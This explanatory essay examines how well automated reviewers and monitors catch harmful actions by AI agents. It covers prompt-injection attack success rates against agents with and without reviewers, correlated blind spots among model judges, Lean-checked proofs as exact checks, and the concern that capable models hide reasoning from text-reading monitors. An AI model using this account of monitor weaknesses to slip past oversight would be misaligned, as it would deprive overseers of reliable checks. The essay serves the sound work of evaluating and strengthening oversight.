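Checking a random sample of the actions that an automated reviewer passes takes a lot of human time when misses are rare. If 1 in 100,000 actions is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of them, about 1 in 590,000 of the actions it passes is harmful. People would have to check around 410,000 passed actions to have an even chance of finding a miss, assuming they recognised it when they saw it. At one a minute, that would occupy 170 people for a working week.

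Testing with planted faults gives an answer much sooner. Anthropic's test used 1,053 dangerous commands, enough to measure the classifier's catch rate to within about two percentage points. But the result applies only to the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

Catch rates can also fall when someone other than the developer designs the test. OpenAI's Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic cases of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page to redirect an agent. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without a reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about 70% of the successes. OpenAI has since released a new version, and Anthropic had an interest in the comparison. No attacks succeeded against the Claude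 models in auto mode, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded without it, so nearly all of that protection came from the agents.

Improving an automated reviewer can make it miss attacks it used to catch. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared attacks that had succeeded against auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The update was clearly worthwhile, but a company that had tested only the old version would have been wrong about which attacks it was protected from.

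The number of blocked actions is a poor substitute for such tests. Gusto, a payroll company, reported that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier works. But a classifier that blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls would block at least one call in 9.5% of 25-call sessions where the agent did nothing wrong.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

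A second reviewer helps most if it catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The human testers caught 137 of the commands it caught, but only six of those it missed. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models.

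Different models also make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority verdict would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

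Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The three leading models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together the models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

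The same idea can be applied to agents. If two reviewers miss shares *p* and *q* of harmful actions, both miss:

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

The table starts with a reviewer that misses 10% and adds a second one. It counts an action as caught if either reviewer flags it, and borrows the correlations from the judging experiment:

| Second reviewer | Correlation | Harmful actions that both miss |
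|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Equally good and independent | 0 | 1% |
| Another leading model, equally good | 0.56 | 6% |
| A weaker model that misses 34% | 0.07 | 4.4% |

The weaker model helps more because its errors are so different. OpenAI makes some use of this by having several monitors, including older models, read its internal sessions. But a model that misses a third of harmful actions would probably also raise many false alarms. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a mixed group of leading and open models reached the right majority verdict slightly less often than the three leading models alone.

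Automated reviewers' errors could be more or less correlated when they spot dangerous actions than when they judge answers. Using a different type of judge may not be enough to remove the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors, even when they came from different vendors, but did not establish why. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so it compares how often the reviewer finds useful faults in Codex's code and in people's code. By late 2025, it had seen no sign that the reviewer was becoming less effective on Codex's code.

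### Proofs that a computer can check

Some checks depend very little on a person's or a model's judgment. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

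On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, even more than Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after establishing four things:

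- **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Several separately written checkers accepted every step. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

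According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the fastest independent checker verified the whole proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads. People needed mathematical judgment only to confirm that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis. That statement is two lines long, although it relies on Mathlib's definitions of terms such as the zeta function.

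Sutherland used Claude Code to run these checks on a proof that Claude had helped to find. That would be a serious weakness in an ordinary review, because the reviewer and the author could share blind spots. It matters much less here because anyone can rerun the checkers, and many people did.

A proof can be verified without anyone fully understanding it. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran separate checks, which also passed, and is preparing an explanation for human readers. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still left thirteen steps without a full written proof. People could be certain of the result long before they could follow the argument, and that certainty would be enough for many kinds of oversight.

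A computer can confirm that a proof matches its statement, but someone has to notice when the statement isn't what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero refutes it.

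Even in mathematics, people sometimes skip this step. The statement of the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A specialist could read them in about 19 hours at the usual pace for code, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the rarest groups. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October, the code for about 38 did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

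### Why most agent work has no exact statement

Agents rarely receive instructions as precise as a theorem. "File the receipts from my trip" leaves open whether a minibar charge is a meal and what to do about a missing receipt. Someone could write rules for those cases, but they would have to think of the cases first. In the coding experiment where the agent's running total ignored refunds, a specification that omitted refunds would have allowed the same error. The classifier's misses also come from vague permission, which a proof checker can't resolve.

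A specification would also have to cover everything the agent must leave alone. A program can confirm that an agent deleted the right ten files, but to confirm that the agent harmed nothing else, it would need an exact definition of harm. Nobody can provide that definition for an email to an unhappy customer.

A program can check some of the work exactly, such as whether an expense is under the nightly cap, a payment goes to an approved account, or two ledgers balance. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible on a much larger scale, so more code could come with proofs that it meets its specification. People would then spend less time reading code and more time reading specifications, which are usually shorter but need at least as much care.

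### Whether monitoring will keep working

For work without an exact specification, people will still depend on monitors whose accuracy may change as agents improve. Many of today's monitors read what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down. Anthropic worries about relying on them because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their text may reveal less (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

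Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. It already runs some of them on its products, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

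An organisation that replaced most of its human reviewers because an automated one caught 90% of planted faults could find that this catch rate did not hold for its next generation of agents. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model behind the reviewer or the agents, and keep enough trained people to take back some of the checking if the rate fell.
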